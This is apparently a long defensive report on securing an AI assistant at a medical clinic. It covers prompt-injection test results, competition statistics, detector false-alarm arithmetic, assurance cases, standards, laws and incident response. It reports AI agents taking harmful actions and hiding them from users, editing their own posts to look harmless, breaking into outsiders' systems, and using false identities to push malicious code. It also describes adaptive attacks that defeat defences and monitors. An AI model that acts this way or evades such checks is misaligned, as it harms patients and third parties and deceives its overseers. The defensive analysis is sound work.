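Known attacks take little effort to run and can show that a system is vulnerable without more sophisticated tests, but a system that resists them may still be easy to hijack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, demonstrated this in a January 2025 blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested agents built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which researchers later tested CaMeL. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time.

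CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on others, so that they couldn't tune an attack to the test tasks. The success rate was 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about a victim's set-up.

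The same staff chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task, and 80% with 25 attempts. Success rates and potential harm varied between tasks. Getting the agent to run a malicious script often worked and could do great damage, while stealing files worked less often but would be far worse than sending a harmless email. The model tested is now two years old, so the results are useful for their method but not as a guide to current products.

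Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their main tool was a loop in which a program proposes an attack, scores the response, and uses the score to propose a better one. This kind of search succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

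Marking the trusted text, for example, had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks as low as 1%, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attack also beat three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times. The attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it.

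Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, with different benchmarks, so the results can't be used to rank them. The study is strong evidence against relying on a filter or a warning in the prompt. However, none of the 12 defences was designed to limit what the agent was allowed to do, so the study isn't evidence against the practice's restrictions on where mail can go.

They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of defence. On a selected set of cases, the people collectively succeeded every time and the search program succeeded 69% of the time, though this compares one program with the best efforts of a crowd. OpenAI has since reported the opposite result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human red-teamers.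 The target, GPT-5.1, was already an old model, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so a small developer can't use it. For now, such a developer should use both people and whatever automated attacker it can get.

Testers have to repeat their tests whenever the developer changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions, because even one setting can affect the results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%. Each retest also needs some new attacks, because the developer will have added defenses against the old ones. Those defenses can also make a system more vulnerable. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training agents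 on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack.

### What public competitions have found

A public competition brings in people a company would never think of hiring. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform, the Arena, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a spring 2025 contest in the Gray Swan Arena, where contestants attacked agents running on 22 models whose names the organisers had hidden. Gray Swan put the attack success rate at between 1.47% and 6.49%, depending on the model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou presented the Arena's results both as a 100% success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats. These figures can all be right because every agent failed at something, but only about 4% of chats produced a failure.

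Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, analyse a later competition on planted instructions. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 that contestants submitted for judging. The gap between the strongest and weakest models also depends on what one counts.

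| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios that somebody broke at least once | 35% | 100% |
| Successful attacks from the whole contest that worked when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of its 37 scenarios, though a buyer who read only the top row might conclude that it was nearly immune. The average would offer little reassurance to a practice whose work resembled one of those 13 scenarios.

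These rates are also lower because, in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it in about half of those cases. The most robust models took it 1% to 3% of the time. A receptionist who sees the action in the answer might step in, but the patient's sister never sees the answer, so the relevant figure for her is the rate of harmful actions, hidden or not.

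The contest favoured the attackers in other respects. They could read the whole conversation before planting their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the attack success rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker can read the assistant's reply and try again.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks over longer conversations on 15 models without added protection. Both work for Cisco, which sells security products. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of single messages and 24.7% of longer conversations, and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 3.6% and 16.2%. Amazon's Nova Micro was more resistant in conversation, where the success rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Testing only single messages can therefore rank models in the wrong order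 as well as understate the risk.

Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that beat Qwen3 VL, a weak model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A developer with a small budget should therefore borrow attacks that have beaten the strongest models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that robustness didn't rise uniformly with a model's general ability, so a developer who buys the most capable model still needs to test it.

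The competition now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Gray Swan's largest contest so far ran until 2 November and offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. On 1 December Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for planted instructions. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 2.3% of attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts, the lowest rate, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a success rate of 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

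Google's model was the weakest in the earlier competition, but its successor leads the tracker, so a company's past results are a poor guide to its new model. Open models generally did worse than closed ones. This should concern the clinic assistant's developer, who built it on an open model and can't assume that the best scores apply to it.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the red team sends the assistant its 300 emails and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has probability p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

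p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. They can reasonably rule out a rate of 5%, but they can't tell 0.5% from zero.

A 1% rate sounds low until an attacker sends 100 messages. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

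1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The assistant reads 2,800 messages a week, so 100 more from this attacker would hardly stand out. To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once below 5%, the success rate per message would have to be about 0.05% or lower. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 5,800 attempts without a success, which a program could run but one tester could not complete in five days.

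Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% within 15. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be 38%. As with Opus 4.6, some cases must be much harder to break than others. The 63% may therefore be too high if the 1% is an average over many kinds of task, but it would be about right if every message had the same chance of success.

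Dependence between attempts can also make a test look better than it was. If the 300 emails were really ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and the rewording made little difference, the testers tried about ten things. The upper bound for ten attempts is 26%. Zorz warns that a red team's many findings may be the same attack repeated, and a large number of failed attacks can be just as repetitive. Even the big competition has this problem. Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate for agents with tools as 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, but they also say that a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence. With different experts, the rate could easily have been outside that interval.

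The more serious limit is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as those tested, in the same proportions. A real attacker can use attacks from outside that pool. In CAISI's experiment, the old attack succeeded about 11% of the time and the new attacks 81%. Thousands more trials of the old attack would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but they would not have shown how much more often the new attacks worked.

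The 300 planted instructions also don't test resistance to the patient's former partner, who sends a polite email in her name that contains no trick for the model to resist. The red team needs a separate plan for this attack, with its own goal and access, and a tester who is good at impersonation.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A practice that can't stop every attack may hope to spot them. Suppose a vendor offers a detector that catches 99% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the assistant's 146,000 messages a year, suppose that one in 10,000 is hostile, which makes 14 or 15. The detector catches about 14 of them. It also flags 1% of all the harmless messages, which is about 1,460. If s is the share of hostile messages it catches, f the share of harmless ones it flags, and h the share of all messages that are hostile, then

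share of alarms that are real = sh / (sh + f(1 − h)).

Here that is just under 1%. A vendor who tested the same detector on a collection in which half the items were hostile could truthfully report that 99% of its alarms were real.

Consent fatigue is likely to set in when there are about a hundred false alarms for every real one, even though checking four false alarms a day, at two minutes each, would take a receptionist only eight minutes. If the detector blocks messages instead of flagging them, about four patients a day will get no answer, possibly including one asking for epilepsy tablets.

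For rare attacks, the false-alarm rate, f, matters more than the share of attacks caught, s, which vendors like to advertise. Raising s from 99% to 100% would catch one extra attack about every seven years, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would spare the practice more than 1,300 false alarms a year. An alarm is also more likely to be real when attacks are more common. During a campaign in which one message in 100 is hostile, the detector would raise about eight alarms a day, and half of them would be real. A sudden doubling in alarms is therefore a reason to examine them more closely rather than assume that the detector has broken.

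The 99% was measured on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the messages that got past detectors looked harmless, and that a detector couldn't flag them without also flagging many more genuine messages. So s falls when an attacker adapts, and the vendor can raise it again only by raising f.

The practice can measure f before buying the detector by running it silently on a week's post. If f is 1%, the detector would flag about 28 of the 2,800 messages. The practice needs the red team to measure s, because most weeks contain no attack.

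### Signs of a weak test

A manager who receives a vendor's test report can look for these faults without repeating the test:

- The testers used only published attacks. The vendor has had time to fix those, and a low score may show nothing more.
- They tried each attack once, although a real attacker can keep trying.
- The report states no budget. "We found no successful attack" could describe an afternoon or a year.
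- The vendor chose the testers, told them what they could try, or decided which results they could publish.

The last of these needs some judgement, because a vendor's money doesn't make a test worthless. Developers helped to pay for the competitions in which all their own models failed. Gray Swan also tests unreleased models for developers in private, with participants who sign non-disclosure agreements, and there can be good reasons for that secrecy. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tracker itself and keeps control of the findings. The manager should ask the vendor whether the testers knew how the defences worked, whether they could change their attacks after seeing them fail, and how many attacks succeeded before the vendor fixed anything.

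## Making the assurance case and using the standards

After the practice has listed the hazards, set restrictions and run tests, someone has to decide whether the clinic assistant is fit to read patients' post. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. Standards and certificates can supply some of the evidence, though often less than a buyer expects.

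### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the assistant can't send a record to an address that isn't on file". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as the mail server's settings or a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers often leave out the argument because the connection seems obvious to them.

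Suppose a vendor supports the claim about addresses with a report that the model resisted 300 hostile emails. The argument is that the model will therefore resist all others, so no record will go to a stranger. Writing this out makes it easy to see that the step from these emails to all others is weak. The server's settings support the claim without that step, because the server rejects a stranger's address whatever the model does.

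Most claims are too broad to support directly with evidence, so the writer divides them into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough to check. British regulators have long asked for cases of this kind in nuclear power, offshore oil and the railways. Under two English health service standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that deploys it each write a clinical safety case, so an English practice may need one for its assistant anyway.

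### A short case for the clinic assistant

The top claim has to state how much harm is too much. Suppose the doctors who own the practice consult a group of patients and relatives and agree on this wording: "Over the next 12 months, version 4 of the assistant, with its listed permissions, will misdirect fewer than one prescription request without anybody noticing, and will give no outsider a way to obtain another person's record by email."

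| | Accidents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim | Fewer than one request a year will go to the wrong pharmacy unnoticed | An outsider who can only send email can't obtain another person's record |
| Argument | Few requests go astray, and pharmacies reject nearly all of those because the patient isn't a current customer | The mail server sends replies only to contact details on file, which the assistant can't change, so even a hijacked assistant can't write to a stranger |
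| Evidence | A count of past errors, and a trial with 100 deliberately misdirected requests | The server's settings, a test of those settings, and 300 hostile emails that all failed |
| Remaining doubts | The error rate may rise when the model or the patients change | The details on file may be wrong, or a former partner may read the patient's mailbox |

At the error rate the practice has already counted, seven or eight of its 15,000 requests a year go to the wrong pharmacy. In the trial, the practice sent one request for each of 100 volunteers to a pharmacy the volunteer doesn't use, and the pharmacies accepted two. At that rate, a misdirected request gets through unnoticed about once in seven years. Even if the pharmacies accept 6%, roughly the highest plausible rate given the trial, it happens about once in two years, which is within the limit.

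For the attack sub-claim, the testers assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. They logged in as the assistant and tried to send mail to strangers, and the server blocked every attempt.

The case doesn't cover a tampered model or a thief with a receptionist's password, both of which the practice rated as severe. A fuller case would have a sub-claim for each, but even a short one should name what it omits, or readers will assume that somebody has dealt with it.

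### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticized safety cases in 2011 because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that engineers do better when they set out to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. She also complained that supporters of safety cases had published opinions and instructions but hardly any data on whether the cases prevent accidents.

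Critics usually cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot air duct. He found that the people involved had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. When BAE Systems handed its work over, 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified, and it hadn't told its customer how many remained.

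Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people close to the equipment. Two other defenders of safety cases, the assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, ask reviewers to attach "defeaters" to a case, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be false. The writers then have to record in the case how they answered each one.

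A reviewer trying to break the practice's case could defeat both sub-claims. The trial used pharmacies with no connection to the volunteers, but many real stray requests go to the patient's former pharmacy, which may still list him as a customer. The man with epilepsy had left town only in the spring, so his old pharmacy could well have confirmed him as a customer. If pharmacies accept a quarter of real stray requests instead of 2%, about two a year get through and the sub-claim is false. The practice could ask each pharmacy when it last served the patient, and repeat the trial with people who have moved.

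The attack sub-claim fails because the mail server controls who receives a message but not what happens when they open it. A hijacked assistant could reply to the patient's correct address and use EchoLeak's picture trick to send details from her record to the attacker. The practice can prevent this by having the server send only plain text. Whoever wrote the case probably stopped looking for weaknesses because they had tested the server and trusted it.

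Independent challenge is therefore a good way to counter confirmation bias, but the Nimrod safety case also shows how it can fail. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Besides independence, a reviewer needs time, access and the authority to withhold approval. The practice could pay the reviewer a fixed fee, whatever the verdict, and ask for the three most likely ways the assistant will hurt somebody this year.

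### Certificates for management systems

A vendor is more likely to hand the practice's manager a certificate than an assurance case, often one for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard that sets requirements for managing information security. The auditor checks that the company has assessed its risks, chosen measures against them, and found and corrected its own lapses. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it could truthfully advertise one that covers its head office but not the team that builds the assistant.

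ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does the same for the management of AI. It is the more useful of the two for third parties because it requires the company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. The manager can ask to see that assessment and check whether it mentions patients' relatives. But the auditor's job is to check that the company has a working process for making such assessments. He doesn't test the assistant by sending it hostile emails, and he may never see it running.

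Neither standard certifies a product as safe. In an assurance case, either certificate is reasonable evidence for a claim such as "the developer will deal properly with a reported fault", but not for the claim that the mail server refuses unknown addresses. The certificates usually last three years, with a check each year, and the developer may replace the model several times in that period.

ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, deals more directly with attacks on AI. According to a consultancy's guide, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and limit it. Annexes link the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to what an attacker might target.

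The standard gives guidance, so a vendor who claims to follow it hasn't necessarily passed a test. A developer could still use its list of threats to check for gaps in the attack half of an assurance case. It would help much less with the accident half. ISO27001security criticizes the standard for largely disregarding design flaws and bugs, and for addressing attacks that concern the system's owner rather than its users or third parties. If that is right, the standard would be of little help in the case of the man with epilepsy.

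### Requirements for the AI system itself

EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, comes closer to what the manager needs because it sets security requirements for AI models and systems. It has thirteen principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The provisions under each principle are compulsory for anyone claiming to conform if they use "shall", and advisory if they use "should".

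| Subject | What EN 304 223 requires | What it only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test before release, and operators test before deployment | Using independent testers with relevant skills |
| Updates | Operators tell end-users before they change a model | Testing a major update as if it were a new model |
| Logs | Operators record what the system and its users do | Analysing the logs for breaches and odd behaviour |
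| Public training data | Developers document where it came from and how they use it | Recording the source and date of each item |
| People affected who aren't users | Nothing | Supporting them during and after a security incident |

Several requirements match measures the practice has already taken. The system may have only the permissions it needs. Where a team relies on human oversight to control a risk, it has to verify the technical measures that make the oversight work. Relying on a receptionist who approves 200 actions a day would be hard to justify under that requirement. Developers also have to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators have to tell end-users. The assistant's developer would presumably have to admit in writing that planted instructions can still get through.

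The recommendations matter as much to a buyer, because a vendor can ignore all of them and still conform. The vendor could test the assistant with its own staff, skip the full retest after a major update, and never read the assistant's logs. The manager can prevent some of this by writing the recommendations into the contract as obligations.

The principle on end-users and affected entities gives little protection to the patient's sister. Its compulsory parts, on how the system uses data and where it might fail, concern end-users. The only provision for affected entities is a recommendation to support them after an incident, and ETSI suggests agreeing on how that support will work in contracts with end-users, but the sister has no contract. The definition of affected entities is also odd, because it covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output.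 A leak of her medical history affects her directly, so on a literal reading she belongs to neither group.

According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an accompanying guide works through the example of a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and schedules appointments, similar to the clinic assistant. Another companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a British site that carries government announcements. A vendor who says the assistant conforms to EN 304 223 should therefore be able to say who assessed it and how.

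Even a careful assessment goes out of date. In discussing its separate specification TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that developers keep updating and retraining. The specification describes automated checks that continue while the system is in use. These would suit a rule such as the one on mail addresses, which a program can test every night, but it is harder to see how a program could check whether someone has thought of a new attack.

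### NIST's unfinished guidance

American guidance is less advanced. NIST publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and is writing "overlays", which select controls and adapt them to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The project took its present name on 20 October 2026, following the executive order on "super intelligence". At that point NIST had issued a concept paper and one annotated outline, and listed no draft overlay.

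The outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI and uses two examples, software that predicts when machines will need repair and software that screens job applicants' CVs. For each control, NIST will state when in the system's life it applies, how to adapt it to AI, and which attack in NIST's taxonomy it addresses. The proposed controls include least privilege, filtering of outputs, fail-safe procedures and differential privacy. NIST planned to release its first drafts in mid-2026 and final versions of the whole series in 2027. The volume on agents is planned last, so the clinic assistant's developer may wait longest for the most relevant part.

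The overlays also assume that an organisation already has NIST's baseline controls for a moderate-impact system. A hospital might, but a practice that relies on a part-time contractor to look after its computers probably doesn't. If it adopted only the AI controls, a thief could still get in through an unpatched laptop. NIST lets organisations adopt only the suggestions that apply to them, so the manager can't check a vendor's claim that it uses the overlays unless it says which controls it has adopted.

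NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader and adds priorities for AI to the agency's existing Cybersecurity Framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes its three subjects as securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first bears directly on whether the assistant is secure. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller one for 2026. The agency now calls the document the *Cyber SI Profile* and was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026. The profile isn't binding, but Mondaq expects that regulators and plaintiffs may use it as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care.

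A manager can use the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published in September 2026 by the OWASP Gen AI Security Project, a software security group, to see where these many documents overlap. It links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. She could look up planted instructions, for example, and find which controls in the vendor's chosen framework address them. A link shows only that two documents deal with the same problem, so she would need other evidence that the vendor has solved it.

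The frameworks don't share a vocabulary. GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reports that OWASP, NIST and five other bodies formed a group in April to coordinate their work. One of its first tasks is to agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". For now, a manager who reads that a product is "safe" under one framework has to look up that framework's definition.

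### Duties before release

The standards discussed so far are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, two laws set requirements that developers must meet before they can sell a product. A British practice may also benefit from these laws, because its supplier is likely to sell the same product in Europe.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Date of application |
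|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
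| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Secure design, no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and security updates | 11 December 2027 |

Article 15 covers both halves of the practice's assurance case. It requires systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and to outsiders who try to change how they behave, for example by poisoning their data or feeding them adversarial examples. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to the dates above, as the National Law Review reported.

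A buyer can easily expect too much of Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for emergency patient triage and some medical devices, but probably not an assistant that books appointments and forwards approved prescriptions, even though its mistakes can put a patient in hospital. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act also lets the provider assess its own system, so a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, doesn't prove that an outsider has tested it.

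Providers who follow a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has formally accepted for the purpose, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. ETSI's EN 304 223 doesn't appear to give providers that presumption yet. Estonia's national standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it, although ETSI says the standard can support the Act's cybersecurity provisions.

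Article 55 covers the model underneath a product if it is a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers have to test these models by attacking them and document the results, though the article itself doesn't require an outside tester. It also doesn't cover the clinic's mail rules or its pharmacy check, so a badly designed assistant could still leak a record even if the model's provider fully complies.

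The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, including remote processing that a product needs to work. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and many services that run entirely online. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, limit the ways an attacker could get in, list their software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but its provider must still show that the system is accurate and robust.

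The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities looks hard to apply to AI agents, because it is widely known that language models can follow planted instructions. A strict reading could keep nearly every agent off the market. Under a more practical reading, this weakness would count only if an attacker could use it to do harm in the finished product. That would favor developers who limit an agent's permissions over those who rely on the model to resist planted instructions.

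Illinois now requires independent audits of AI developers by law, which addresses the main weakness of self-assessment. How much an audit proves depends on what the auditors measure. If they compare a developer's conduct with its own published safety plan, they can show whether it kept its promises, but a cautious developer with a strict plan may look worse than a careless one with a vague plan. Auditors who can also run their own tests, or report that the plan is too weak, provide much better evidence. Legally required independence does not guarantee a thorough audit. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems but still failed to scrutinise its safety case properly, and auditors who depend on developers for future contracts have a reason to be less thorough.

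### What to ask about a certificate or report

A manager should be able to answer these questions before she counts a certificate, audit or test report as evidence. If the document doesn't contain the answers, she can ask the vendor.

- **What did they examine?** It could be a company's procedures, a model on its own, or the whole assistant with its tools and permissions. On an ISO certificate, the scope statement says which teams and services it covers. If the assistant's name isn't there, the vendor should explain why the certificate is relevant.
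- **Which version?** The answer should identify the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its permissions, each with a date or version number. "The current version" was true on the day somebody wrote it. The manager can compare the list with what the practice actually runs.
- **Who did the work?** For a certificate, she can check whether a national accreditation body recognises the firm that issued it. For a test, she should ask who chose and paid the testers.
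- **What access did they have?** An auditor may have read documents and interviewed staff without touching the system. Testers may have had only the chat window, or they may have had the settings, the logs and a description of every defence. A finding of "no problems" means more when the examiners could see more.
- **Against which attackers?** The manager can compare the report with the practice's own threat model and mark each attacker it leaves out. If the report covers only attacks, it gives no evidence about accidents.
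- **What would void the result?** Any change that calls for a retest should send somebody back to the evidence, and so should a published attack that beats one of the defences. The contract should state who has to tell the practice about such changes, how quickly, and whether the assistant keeps working in the meantime.

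## Handling incidents and answering to the people harmed

Suppose a patient calls a clinic because its AI assistant has emailed her somebody else's test results. The clinic manager doesn't know whether a fault or an attack caused it, how many other patients have received the wrong results, or whether the assistant is still sending them. The manager has to act before knowing any of this, and some of her first actions could destroy evidence of the cause.

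### From the first alarm to the restart

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover incident handling from preparation to public reporting. The agencies wrote them for laboratories that train and test AI agents, but according to the National Law Review they can also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

| Stage | The agencies' practices | A version for the clinic |
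|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready. | A switch that stops outgoing mail, and a named person who may use it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | A nightly check that each letter went to the patient it describes |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down the unwanted activity. | Stop the mail, then copy the logs before anyone changes a setting |
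| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Rerun the messages that went wrong |
| Report | 8. Work with the parties affected. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell the patients, the regulator and the developer's other customers |

Most of the preparation is clerical. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, advises listing every identity and key an AI system uses, mapping where its data goes, writing down how it fails, and drawing a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what staff can switch off without stopping essential work, and what would happen if they did nothing. At the practice, stopping all outgoing mail would delay some replies, while stopping the whole assistant could leave somebody without epilepsy tablets. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far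 an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to.

A hijacked agent is harder to detect because it uses its own valid login. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May doubted whether ordinary monitoring of networks and logins would catch planted instructions or a change in a model's behaviour. One simple remedy, which the agencies also suggest, is a canary, meaning bait that no legitimate task would touch. The practice could add an invented patient to its database and raise an alarm whenever the assistant opens her record. The agencies also want developers to attack their own monitors, since an AI monitor that reads an agent's output may follow instructions hidden in it.

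Containment has to cover everything the agent can reach. Disconnecting one computer won't stop an agent that still has working credentials for the mail server and the records database, so responders have to revoke those credentials too. The developer should also pause the assistant at other clinics that run the same version. Some of these steps have to be automatic, because agents can do damage faster than people can respond.

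A conventional program usually repeats its mistake when it gets the same input again. A language model may not, because software picks each token from a set of probabilities. Suppose the assistant mishandles a particular message 2% of the time. An investigator who replays it once will probably see nothing wrong. She needs 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹), and those replays are informative only if everything else is the same as on the day. The practice and the developer therefore need to keep:

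- the exact version of the model, preferably the weights themselves, and its settings;
- the standing instructions, and every email, document and stored memory that was in the prompt;
- each tool call with its time and result, including calls that a rule refused;
- any reasoning the model wrote out;
- the credentials it used and the approvals people gave.

The agent mustn't be able to edit these records. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent in one of its tests had edited its own public posts to make them look harmless, according to *For the General Counsel*, a comparison of that summer's incidents by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. AISI had only the model provider's summary of the agent's reasoning, and cautioned that the summary might be less faithful than the original.

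Keeping evidence conflicts with the earlier advice to delete patients' messages after 30 days. Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking which records would still exist 90 days after an event, and under a strict 30-day rule the text of the messages would be gone by then. The practice can keep its record of what the assistant sent and to whom for longer than 30 days, and suspend all deletion as soon as anyone reports a problem.

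Suppose the investigation finds that a clerk imported a file of contact details with misaligned rows, so that 40 patients had someone else's address. The assistant broke no rule, because it wrote only to addresses on file. To recover, the practice corrects the addresses and replays the 40 messages to confirm that each reply now goes to the right patient. It should also replay them with the faulty file to see whether the new nightly check would have caught the error.

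When an incident happens during training and the laboratory penalises whatever the monitor flagged and carries on, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it. The agencies ask for "training-safe" recovery, which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time.

### When developers' own agents reached outsiders

Several organisations had to handle real incidents in 2026 after AI agents they were testing reached other people's systems.

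| Whose test | What happened to outsiders | When the outsiders knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems for about four and a half days | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July | Hugging Face went to the police; OpenAI planned tighter network controls, more monitoring and a central incident response process |
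| Anthropic | Models got into the production systems of three organisations, and one model published a malicious software package | Anthropic told them on 27 July, though the earliest intrusion was in April | Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took on an independent review |
| UK AISI | An agent used false identities to press volunteers on an open-source project to accept malicious code | The agent contacted them directly between 25 and 28 July | AISI contained the activity within about an hour of an alert; GitHub, the site that hosts the project, suspended the agent's account and helped to warn users |

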